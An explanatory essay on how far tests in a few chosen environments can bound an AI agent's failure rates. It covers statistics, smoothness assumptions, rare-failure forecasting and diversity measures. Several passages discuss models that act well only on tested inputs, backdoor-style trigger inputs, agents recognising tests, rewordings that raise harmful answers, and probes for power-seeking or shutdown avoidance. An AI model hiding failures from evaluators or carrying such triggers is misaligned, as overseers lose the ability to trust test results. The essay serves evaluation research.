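# Choosing a few very different test environments to bound an AI agent's behaviour

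## The question and the terms it needs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent roughly as an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads its instructions and the results of its earlier actions and writes the next action as text. Developers test agents before release, but testing takes time and money, and an agent in daily use meets far more situations than anyone can test beforehand. One response is to test only a few situations, chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. The question is whether good behaviour in those few limits what the agent will do in all the untested ones.

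### One agent and its possible situations

An AI agent can work as an office assistant with access to a company's email, calendar, files and customer database. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested agents of this kind on 12 routine tasks. In one task, the agent schedules a follow-up meeting with an outside firm and emails a summary of the last meeting to everyone who attended. The meeting notes include a reminder, meant only for the company's staff, to decide whether to sue the firm. The agent handles the task well if it sends the reminder to the staff but leaves it out of the summary for the outside firm.

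Almost everything around this agent can change. The user's instructions may be exact or vague. The agent may have only an email tool, or a web browser and a payment system as well. The reminder about the lawsuit may have its own paragraph or appear halfway through a sentence about delivery dates. The pressure on the agent varies too. In another of the 12 tasks, a simulated customer kept pushing for supplier names and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed that task every time but broke at least one data-handling rule in every run. Oversight also varies, with some users wanting to approve each email and others telling the agent to settle doubtful cases itself. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately built this range into the test cases they generated.

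If instructions, tools, data, pressure and oversight had only ten settings each, there would be 100,000 combinations, and ten is far too few for something like the contents of a mailbox. Language models often act differently on a second try, so a tester might want ten runs of each combination, or a million runs in total. At a minute per run, one after another, they would take almost two years. In the Singapore and Korea study, mean run times ranged from 28 seconds to 13 minutes, and each institute gave each model 120 runs. Running tests in parallel would take less time but wouldn't reduce the cost.

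### Environments, levels and policies

An *environment* is everything an agent acts in during a task: the situation, the tools, the data, the instructions and the other parties. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version, in which an environment has a set of possible states, a set of actions open to the agent, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent sees, and a reward that scores the outcome.

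A designer usually leaves some parameters of the environment adjustable. A *level* is the environment with all of those parameters fixed. The word comes from video games, and the typical research example is a maze. In the mazes of *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), a level fixes the positions of the goal and obstacles, while the rules of movement and the reward stay the same across levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) uses a level editor as an analogy for the environment before its parameters are fixed. For the email assistant, a level would be one mailbox, calendar and set of files, one list of tools, one request in one wording, and one way for the other people to respond.

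The *environment space* is the set of all levels that the parameters allow. Its designer decides how wide it is, and even a large test set can cover a narrow space. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft test suite with 206 email and office scenarios in 16 categories, in which the evaluated agents had 46 tools. Every scenario used the same synthetic mailbox of 65 messages, belonging to one fictional employee, so the results don't show how an agent would cope with a different mailbox, however varied the requests were.

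A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A language-model agent's policy takes the whole history of the task so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. It depends on both the model and the *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The two institutes ran the same models on the same tasks with the same scoring criteria, but each built its own scaffold and tool environment. On the six tasks that Singapore developed, one model met every correctness criterion in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's setup and in 21 of 60 in Korea's. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and applying it to the same model in another scaffold is already an extrapolation.

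The last term is the *deployment distribution*, which is how often each kind of environment occurs in real use. Theorists write it as a probability for each environment. Nobody has those probabilities for a real email assistant, and logs of past use are the nearest substitute.

### Four senses of a bound

A *bound* is a stated limit on a failure rate, a loss or a worst case that holds beyond the levels tested, given stated assumptions. People who hope to bound an agent's behaviour with a few tests can have four different aims, and evidence that helps with one may be useless for another. Here f(θ) is the chance that the agent fails in level θ, where "fails" means whatever the tester cares about, such as leaking the reminder.

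A company choosing whether to install the assistant may want to limit its *average failure rate* in use, which is the average of f(θ) with each level weighted by its share of the deployment distribution. For this it needs a sample of levels from real use or good knowledge of the weights. EmailBench shows how much the weights matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model with the best overall score of those tested, passed 8 of 9 folder tasks and 2 of 12 tasks that changed the calendar. At those rates, its average success would be 74% in an office where four requests in five concern folders and the rest concern the calendar. If those proportions were swapped, it would be 31%. The model's overall score on the suite, 33.5%, is not an estimate of either average or of the rate for any actual office, because Singh and colleagues chose topics using records of what people asked a prototype to do, but then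 deliberately added past failures and neglected functions. Any set chosen for variety has this problem, since rare situations make up a far larger share of it than they do of real use.

A *worst-case* bound limits the largest value of f(θ) over all levels, so it doesn't depend on the deployment distribution. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to collect a reward in a square room, always placing the reward in the southern quarter. The agent succeeded 98.6% of the time there, but when they moved the reward, success fell to 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. If rewards in deployment nearly always lie in the south, the average success rate is excellent, but the worst-case success rate is still at most 23%. It may be lower, because the northern figure is an average over many positions. To establish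 a worst-case bound, a tester needs either results for every level, which Déletang and colleagues call "typically intractable", or a reason to believe that no untested level is much worse than the tested ones. A search that finds no bad levels is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was.

Someone comparing products may only need a small test set to *preserve the ranking*, which means that the agents come out in the same order on it as they would on the full range. To check this, the tester needs results for several agents on the same levels and must compare the resulting order with the order on a larger or different set. If a test is harder for every agent to the same degree, their scores fall but their order stays the same, so a small set can rank agents correctly even when it mispredicts their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found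 that, across eight benchmarks, small subsets of tasks kept predicting the order of agents after scaffolds changed, while their predictions of the scores got worse. The data-leakage study shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In Singapore's setup, the model labelled B broke no data-handling rule in any of its 60 runs on Singapore's six tasks, but on the six that Korea developed it had a clean record in only 33 of 55 scored runs. It was the safest of the three models both times, though the other two changed places. The first six tasks would therefore have correctly identified the safest model but badly underestimated how often it leaks data.

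The fourth aim is to estimate a *propensity*, which is how readily a model takes a kind of action when it has the opportunity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes propensity from capability with the example of a model that knows how to explain making a bioweapon but declines to. An agent can have a clean test record because it has a low propensity for the harmful action or because it lacks the capability. For example, an agent that never manages to send the meeting summary cannot leak the reminder in it. Baek and colleagues therefore scored a safety criterion only when the agent reached the step where it could have violated it. This excluded 19% of the criteria in one combination of model, tasks and setup.

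Evidence of propensity has to come from levels where the agent can take a harmful route but can also finish the task another way. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which would complete the task, and then sends messages that increase the pressure. An estimate from a few levels can bound behaviour in others only if the propensity is fairly stable across levels, which needs separate evidence. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that capability testing has formal models relating an agent's ability to a task's difficulty, while propensity has mostly been measured with simple averages, and it proposes a formal model for propensity.

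### Training sets and test sets

Much of the research on choosing environments concerns training, in which an agent acts in the environments and receives rewards that are used to adjust its network and so change its policy, whereas a test set measures a fixed policy. As Li and colleagues note, the same environments often serve both uses. This makes it easy to assume that results about one use apply to the other.

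If a training procedure searches for levels where the agent does badly, those levels are good candidates for a test, but the procedure's guarantees do not carry over to testing so directly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study training that aims to keep the largest *regret* small. Regret is the return the best policy could earn on a level minus the return this policy earns there. They prove that if training comes close enough to this objective, the resulting policy does nearly as well as possible under any deployment distribution over the same environment space. This is a strong worst-case result, but it applies to a policy already known to have low regret on every level, and someone testing an already trained agent would have to find out whether that is true.

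The number of levels also matters differently for training and testing. Training can use a great many levels, and a poor choice among them tends to produce a weaker agent, which later tests may catch. No later test can catch a poor choice of levels for the final test. Testing an agent on the levels it trained on is worse still. Déletang and colleagues describe this as unfortunately common in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, and say it usually hides a failure to generalise. The number of levels is a poor guide to quality for either purpose. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) recommends that builders of large environment collections also report whether the environments run properly, whether their scoring is reliable, and what they cover. According to Li and colleagues, ways to check that environments work correctly are well established,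 but ways to measure their diversity remain under-researched.

### The case for a few very different environments, and the doubt

The case begins with redundancy. An agent that has correctly filed forty emails will probably file the forty-first, and the forty-first test has taught the tester very little. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put numbers on this for rankings of models, using about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They treat a score as a mixture of lasting differences between models and accidents of the test. Leaving out the terms for scaffolds, their measure of reliability is

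S / (S + B/b + T/(b·t))

where S is the variance due to lasting differences, B the variance that arises because particular models happen to suit particular benchmarks, T the variance tied to single tasks, b the number of benchmarks and t the number of tasks in each. Adding tasks to one benchmark shrinks only the last term. If the total number of tasks b·t stays fixed and the tester spreads them over more benchmarks, B/b shrinks at no extra cost in tasks. In their projections, moving from one benchmark to nine with the same task budget raised reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Within a benchmark, even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would have added at most 0.097, because the benchmarks used so few scaffolds.

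Agent runs are also expensive, and the total cost of running a benchmark on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) varies by orders of magnitude, so a tester has good reason to avoid paying twice for the same information. The result of Hardy and colleagues concerns rankings and treats benchmarks as draws from a pool of similar instruments. They also say that adding an arbitrary new benchmark is not necessarily better than adding more tasks. Their result favours variety over repetition, but it does not show that the most extreme variety is best or that it limits any agent's worst case.

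The doubt is about how an agent behaves in environments that fall between the tested ones. By definition, a policy need not behave similarly in similar levels. Chen and colleagues argue that even with the tools and environment unchanged, a small change in the user's request can make an agent act unsafely where it had previously asked for confirmation. In an email case they found, the agent replied to the right invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious, thread. A test with only one invoice in the mailbox would have missed this, and so would a very different test, such as one about booking flights. Model B shows a similar problem. Its 60 clean runs came from six distinct office tasks, and its runs on six more office tasks were not all clean. Repeating the first six would probably not have revealed the problem, which supports testing a variety of tasks. But nobody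 could have known from the first six alone which tasks were missing.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". To rule one out with a small set of environments, the tester also has to make an assumption about how the levels were drawn, or about how far behaviour can change from one level to the next.

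## What a finite set of tests can guarantee

The easiest assumption to work with is that the tester picks levels at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real use. Even a modest number of tests is then enough to bound the agent's average failure rate.

### Random draws without a failure

Let p be the average failure rate in use, meaning f(θ) averaged over the deployment distribution. If a tester draws one level at random from that distribution and runs the agent in it once, the chance that the run fails is p. If the tester does this n times, independently, the chance that no run fails is (1 − p)^n.

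A high p makes a clean record unlikely. The tester can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 10 clean draws, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, so the limit is about 26%. For 300 clean draws it is just under 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

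Reducing the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many tests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. For large n the formula is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medicine has used this shortcut for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who might put a complication's rate at zero because they had not yet seen it.

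The upper limit on a failure rate can be well above the best guess. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent take a type of action unattended after ten clean reviews. After ten clean trials, the upper limit is 25.9%, but if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh trial is 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

The formula does not include the size of the environment space, so 300 random draws work as well for a billion possible levels as for a thousand. This makes random sampling very attractive for an agent that faces a huge range of situations, but the bound covers only the average. If the agent always fails in one kind of level, and that kind makes up one use in 10,000, then 300 random draws will miss that kind 97% of the time.

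Small test suites can easily miss rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the formula to safety benchmarks for language models. If a model safely handles all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of handling all 520 safely. For a model that fails once in 10,000 requests, it would take 29,956 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Kaur concludes that such suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The problem is worse for agents, because each trial costs far more than a single prompt.

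Even a low limit on the failure rate can allow many failures in total. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

For tasks with several steps, the risk over many attempts also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers split the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. If every failure in real use sent the agent back to the beginning, these results would show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the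 task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent kept all its progress, the same forty runs would support that bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, which the test cannot check.

### What a hand-picked set loses

The derivation assumed that each test was an independent draw from the deployment distribution. If a designer instead picks ten levels because they are very different, that assumption fails, and the chance of a clean run is no longer necessarily 1 − p. In the extreme case Kaur describes, all of a model's failures could lie in a region that the test distribution almost never reaches but deployment reaches almost every time. A clean test result then puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

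*ZeroGate* (2026) describes software that decides whether an AI agent's action may go ahead. The software's core approved none of 1,360 test inputs that it should have held back. If those inputs were a random sample, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong approvals would be 0 to 0.28%. *ZeroGate* reports this interval but says it does not establish an error rate for deployment, because people wrote the inputs and many of the inputs are closely related.

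Related tests are a problem even when nobody has chosen them for effect. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, in which n tests in groups of m are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the tests are worth less than 30% of their number.

Model B in the data-leakage study, for example, had 60 clean runs across six tasks. If those runs were independent draws, they would give an upper limit of 4.9% on its failure rate, but it failed 40% of the time on the other six tasks. Counting the six clean tasks as the draws, instead of the 60 runs, would have given a limit of 39%. Neither limit was a guarantee, because nobody drew the tasks at random, but the second would have been much less misleading.

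A hand-picked set can also overestimate how often an agent will fail. If the designer chose levels that are harder than ordinary use, the agent will probably fail less often in deployment than in the test. But the test results don't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Kaur compared the prompts of two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks are therefore unlike ordinary use, but as Kaur points out, they may still be close to what real attackers send.

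One way to keep some variety and still have a guarantee is to draw levels at random from a deliberately varied distribution whose proportions the tester knows. If no kind of level is more than c times as common in use as in this distribution, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test distribution. If 300 draws produce no failures and c = 5, the limit on the failure rate in use is about 5%.

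Another approach is to divide all uses into categories and test levels drawn at random from each. Suppose there are ten categories, the tester draws 30 levels from each, and all 300 runs are clean. If any category had a failure rate above 9.5%, its 30 runs would have had less than a 5% chance of all being clean. So with 95% confidence, no category has a failure rate above 9.5%, and neither does any mixture of the ten. The tester no longer needs to know how common each category is, but the limit is much looser than the 1% that 300 clean runs from a single known mixture would have given.

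The same reasoning gives weak limits for very small sets. With one random level from each of ten categories, all clean, the limit on the worst category is 95%, which is practically no limit. The 26% limit still holds for the plain average across the ten categories. Such a set can therefore limit an average in which all categories count equally, but it provides almost no information about any one category.

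### Bounds from smoothness

If the tester wants to choose levels freely, the assumption has to be about the agent. Suppose that there is a way to measure the distance between any two levels, and that the failure rate changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose also that every level in the environment space lies within a distance r of some tested level. For any untested level θ, take the nearest tested level. The failure rate in θ is at most the rate in that tested level plus L·r. So for every level in the space,

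f(θ) ≤ (highest tested failure rate) + L·r

If the highest tested rate is 2%, L is 1 and r is 0.1, no level anywhere has a failure rate above 12%.

This worst-case bound holds for any deployment distribution over the same space. It also gives the first solid reason to choose levels that differ as much as possible. For a fixed number of tests, spreading them out keeps r small by avoiding the large gaps that clustering leaves. The next section covers several algorithms for doing this, though none can get around a basic limit on how much space a few tests can cover.

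Suppose a level has d adjustable parameters, each running from 0 to 1, so the environment space is a unit cube in d dimensions. Define the distance between two levels as the largest difference in any single parameter. A test then covers all levels within 0.1 of it in every parameter, which form a cube with sides of 0.2. Five such cubes fit along each edge, so covering the whole space takes 5^d tests. No arrangement of fewer tests can cover it, because each test covers at most 0.2^d of the volume.

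*Making good grids*, from a textbook on motion planning for robots, states that with k tests in d dimensions, the largest gap r is at least 1/(2m), where m is the d-th root of k, rounded down to a whole number. The table applies this rule to 1,000 tests.

| Adjustable parameters (d) | Tests needed for r = 0.1 | Smallest possible r with 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.17 |
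| 12 | 244,140,625 | 0.5 |

The last figure in the table, an r of 0.5 for 1,000 tests in 12 dimensions, is no better than a single test in the exact centre of the cube would give. The first improvement comes at 4,096 tests, when r falls to 0.25. An email assistant has far more than 12 things that can vary, and many of them, such as whether the agent has a payment tool, are either on or off. Two levels that differ in such a switch are a full unit apart, so every combination of switches needs its own tests.

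The formula also treats the failure rates in the tested levels as known, but a tester has to estimate each one from repeated runs. Ten clean runs in each of 25 levels show only, with 95% confidence, that no tested level has a failure rate above 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs per level, or 7,475 in total, for a space with just two parameters.

All of this depends on L, and for agents built on language models nobody knows a distance for which L is reliably small. Some evidence suggests that the obvious candidate, similarity of meaning, doesn't work. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing what they asked for. They estimated how likely several small open models were to give a harmful answer to each version. Microsoft's Phi-4 had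 about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how such beliefs can be "most potently spread".

Any distance based on meaning would put those two requests very close together. If they are 0.01 apart, L has to be at least 19. When r is larger than about 0.05, the bound exceeds 100% and excludes nothing.

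Some of the sensitivity that Angell and colleagues found is less damaging. For another request, rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. The chance rose by more than eight orders of magnitude, but the smoothness bound depends on absolute change, which is only 0.0015 here. Both examples also use the worst of 25 rewordings, and the models answered single messages instead of working through tasks. An agent takes many steps, so a small difference has more chances to grow, but the agent also has chances to notice a mistake. Chen and colleagues' invoice case suggests that at least some agents are far from smooth.

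Tests can only establish a lower limit on L. For example, if two tested levels are 0.2 apart and have failure rates of 1% and 9%, L must be at least 0.4. But the failure rate may change much more steeply at untested levels between them. The tester has to get an upper limit on L from another source, such as knowledge of how the agent works.

### Why some assumption is always needed

More thorough testing can't remove the need for these assumptions. Suppose one policy acts well in every level, while a second has a list of the tested levels, acts exactly like the first in those, and does harm in all others. The two produce the same test results, so any method of calculating a limit from the results gives the same number for both. To hold for the second policy, the limit has to allow for failure in every untested level, which makes it useless for the first policy too. More runs don't help, and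 neither do more levels if they are also on the list.

Random draws seem to escape this argument because the second policy needs its list before the test begins. If the tester draws levels at random after training has ended, from a space too large to list, nearly all of them will be missing from the list and the test will reveal the harm. The zero-failure bound therefore needs assumptions about the draw, but none about how the policy behaves from one level to the next. The smoothness bound instead allows any choice of levels but excludes the second policy by assumption, because that policy's failure rate jumps from 0 to 1 right beside a tested level.

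Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the argument into numbers. The setting has a safe model and an unsafe one that differ only on certain trigger inputs. A random test input is a trigger with probability ε, and an input in real use is a trigger with probability δ, which is larger. Let g be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others for the unsafe model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that after m random tests, any method of estimating the loss in deployment has an expected error of at least

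(δ·g / 4) · (1 − ε)^m

for one of the two models. If triggers make up one test input in 10,000 but half of all real inputs, and g is 1, then 1,000 tests leave an expected error of at least 11 percentage points. No statistical method can reduce it, because the tests have most likely never touched a trigger.

A tester who chooses each test based on earlier results might do better. To cover this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that each input has the same chance ε of being one. The minimum error becomes (ε·g / 4)(1 − mε), which is only about 0.002 percentage points in the same example, because triggers are now about as rare in use as in testing. To make triggers common in use and still hide them from an adaptive tester, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic trigger that only someone with a secret key can construct. This proves that such a model is possible, but it is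 not evidence that ordinary training produces one.

The result for random tests does not require anything so unusual. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested where snow is rare and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. A later section covers the more troubling case of an agent that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

If an agent leaks the reminder about the lawsuit in one tested level, its worst case is at least that bad, whatever it does in other levels. Clean results, however, can show that the worst case is good only with the assumptions above about other levels.

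### Forecasting rare failures from the tail

So far a run has counted as either clean or failed, which throws away information. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and one that never does will almost certainly look the same after ten runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each test came to failing and use the tests that came closest to predict failures at a much larger scale.

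For each query, they measure its *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate p by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is one specific answer, the model's own word-by-word probabilities give p directly. Jones and colleagues then convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out the values close to zero. They keep only the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. For each of these they take S, the fraction of queries with a higher score, and fit a straight line through the ten points:

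log S = a·ψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Setting S to 1/n, solving for ψ and converting the result back to a probability gives a forecast of the score that only one query in n will exceed.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the tail of this plot is approximately straight. They support this choice by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then check it against data.

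Each time n grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The factor is two thirds. Extrapolating at this rate gives a probability of about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000. A tester who had sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

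To test the method, the team needed a "deployment" large enough to contain rare failures but small enough to measure. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries that tried to obtain instructions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of each before safety training. In most experiments, the behaviour tested for was a model producing one specific harmful sentence.

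Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, made by fitting a line to the ten highest scores, were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. The comparison method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders on average. The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by much more. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the probability in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%.

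The method also forecasts the total risk, which is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. The method used 1,000 queries to forecast the total risk for up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

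Another experiment is closer to testing an agent in different environments. The team wrote about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. They asked a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each prompt, with one option being to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above one half, the errors were closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

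Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they test only a change in scale. Their largest extrapolation covers three orders of magnitude, while real deployments involve millions or billions of queries. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work, and attackers adapt their queries to the model. Because the line is fitted to ten points, random variation in the sample can also shift it. The forecast has a record of past errors, and it lacks the stated confidence level of the zero-failure bound.

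Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force takes a lot of compute, which is why Jones and colleagues relied so much on fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues address this problem. They first show how much we miss by checking only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models and compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random samples per request.

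| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 samples each time, they use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, so the altered model often gives harmful answers. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's chance of giving a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough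 to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to predict the risk from unseen queries. If a fraction F of queries have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. They measured F directly on the evaluation set, without fitting a tail. This worked well when they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% as the "deployment". The test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split put versions of nearly every request on both sides. Without a fitted tail, the method also can't predict a harm probability higher than the highest in the evaluation set.

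Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. Their experiments cover only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. They give formulas for longer conversations but did not test them. For an agent, each sample's weight would be a product over every step of the task, and such products tend to vary so much that a few samples can dominate the estimate.

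Neither kind of forecast works with a handful of levels chosen for their differences. The third-highest score among 1,000 random queries marks roughly the top 0.3% of use, but the third-highest among ten hand-picked levels doesn't correspond to any share of use, so there is no S to put into the formula. If a policy fails only outside the tested levels, there would also be no near-failures to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test, which would supply the random draws as long as future use resembles the past.

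## Measuring how different environments are and picking a spread-out set

The tester can choose any levels for the smoothness bound, but the bound is tightest when the levels are spread out. Spreading them out requires a way to measure the distance between two levels. Several measures are available, and they often give different results.

### Parameters and wording

The simplest way to measure the distance between two levels is to compare their parameters. For the email assistant, a tester could count how many settings differ, such as the tools, the degree of oversight and the pressure from a customer. But it isn't obvious how to weigh these changes against each other, such as whether one extra tool is a bigger change than a hundred extra emails. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023) point out in *Generalization through Diversity* that the right scaling depends on the domain, and warn that parameters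 can leave out much of what matters. In one of their test domains, a simulated two-legged robot walks over rough ground. Eight parameters set features such as the range of gap widths, but a random process generates the actual terrain, so two levels with almost identical parameters can be very different to walk across.

A mailbox can't be described by a short list of parameters, so a tester might compare the text of different mailboxes instead. A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Comparing embeddings takes little compute even for thousands of levels, since the tester doesn't have to run the agent. But the risk in a level can depend on a detail that barely affects the embedding.

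Suppose that in level A the agent emails a meeting summary to five colleagues, and the notes include the reminder about the lawsuit. Level B is the same except that one of the five addresses belongs to the outside firm. Level C takes place in a hospital, with different names and a different confidential reminder, and all the recipients are staff. A and B have nearly identical wording, while C is worded very differently. But the agent should behave the same way in A and C, whereas in B it must leave the reminder out of one email. A tester who picks two levels with very different wording could easily choose A and C, and would then never test whether the agent leaks the reminder to an outsider.

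Conversely, an agent can perform very differently in environments that have the same rules. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, built software that generates small text-based games for testing agents. It keeps each game's rules separate from its "skin", the text that the agent sees, so the same rules can appear under different descriptions. To test how much the skin matters, they inverted what the agent saw in three games. In a grid world, they swapped the symbols for walls and open squares but left the legend unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, worked out from a successful move that the symbols were swapped, but it still scored zero within the 40 steps allowed. Across the three games, its score fell by 68.8% on average. The grid world was also a simplified version of the original game, so that comparison isn't exact, but the scores in the other two games fell by a third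 and by almost three quarters.

### Activations

A third option is to use a language model's *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer of its network to the next as it processes a text. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how well a set of harmful prompts covers the kinds of harm a tester cares about. It first records the activations in the model's middle layers for a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts. It then uses a standard statistical method to find the 64 directions in which those activations vary most, and scores every test prompt along each direction.

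Six criteria summarise the scores of a whole test set. The simplest is the share of the 64 directions in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. Another divides the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and counts how many the test set reaches. A third counts how many of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions have a single prompt that scores highly in both, because attacks often combine several ideas.

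Older coverage measures count the neurons that a test set activates, so they rise with any change in the text. When Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to their test sets, these measures rose by an average of 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another, while the new criteria rose by 0.8% and 2.7%. Adding attacks that had succeeded against the model raised the new criteria by 7.7% and 17.9%.

But the criteria depend heavily on the calibration prompts. Average coverage was 25% lower when the test prompts came from kinds of harm missing from the calibration set than when the kinds matched. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the criteria measure what they are meant to. It also means that a new kind of harm adds relatively little to the score, so a test set can look thorough while missing a danger nobody thought to include. The experiments used single prompts and open models with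 7 to 13 billion parameters. An agent's activations change at every step, so a tester would have to decide which steps to compare.

### Behaviour

*Generalization through Diversity* measures how different two levels are by comparing what the agent does in them. The method runs the current policy in both levels and records how often each combination of state and action occurs. It then computes the *Wasserstein distance* between the two records, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. For example, if an agent in a corridor splits its time equally between squares 1 and 2 in one level, and between squares 2 and 3 in another, each half of the probability can move along by one square, so the distance is 1. A more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite when the agent visits entirely different states in the two levels, so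 it can't show how different those levels are.

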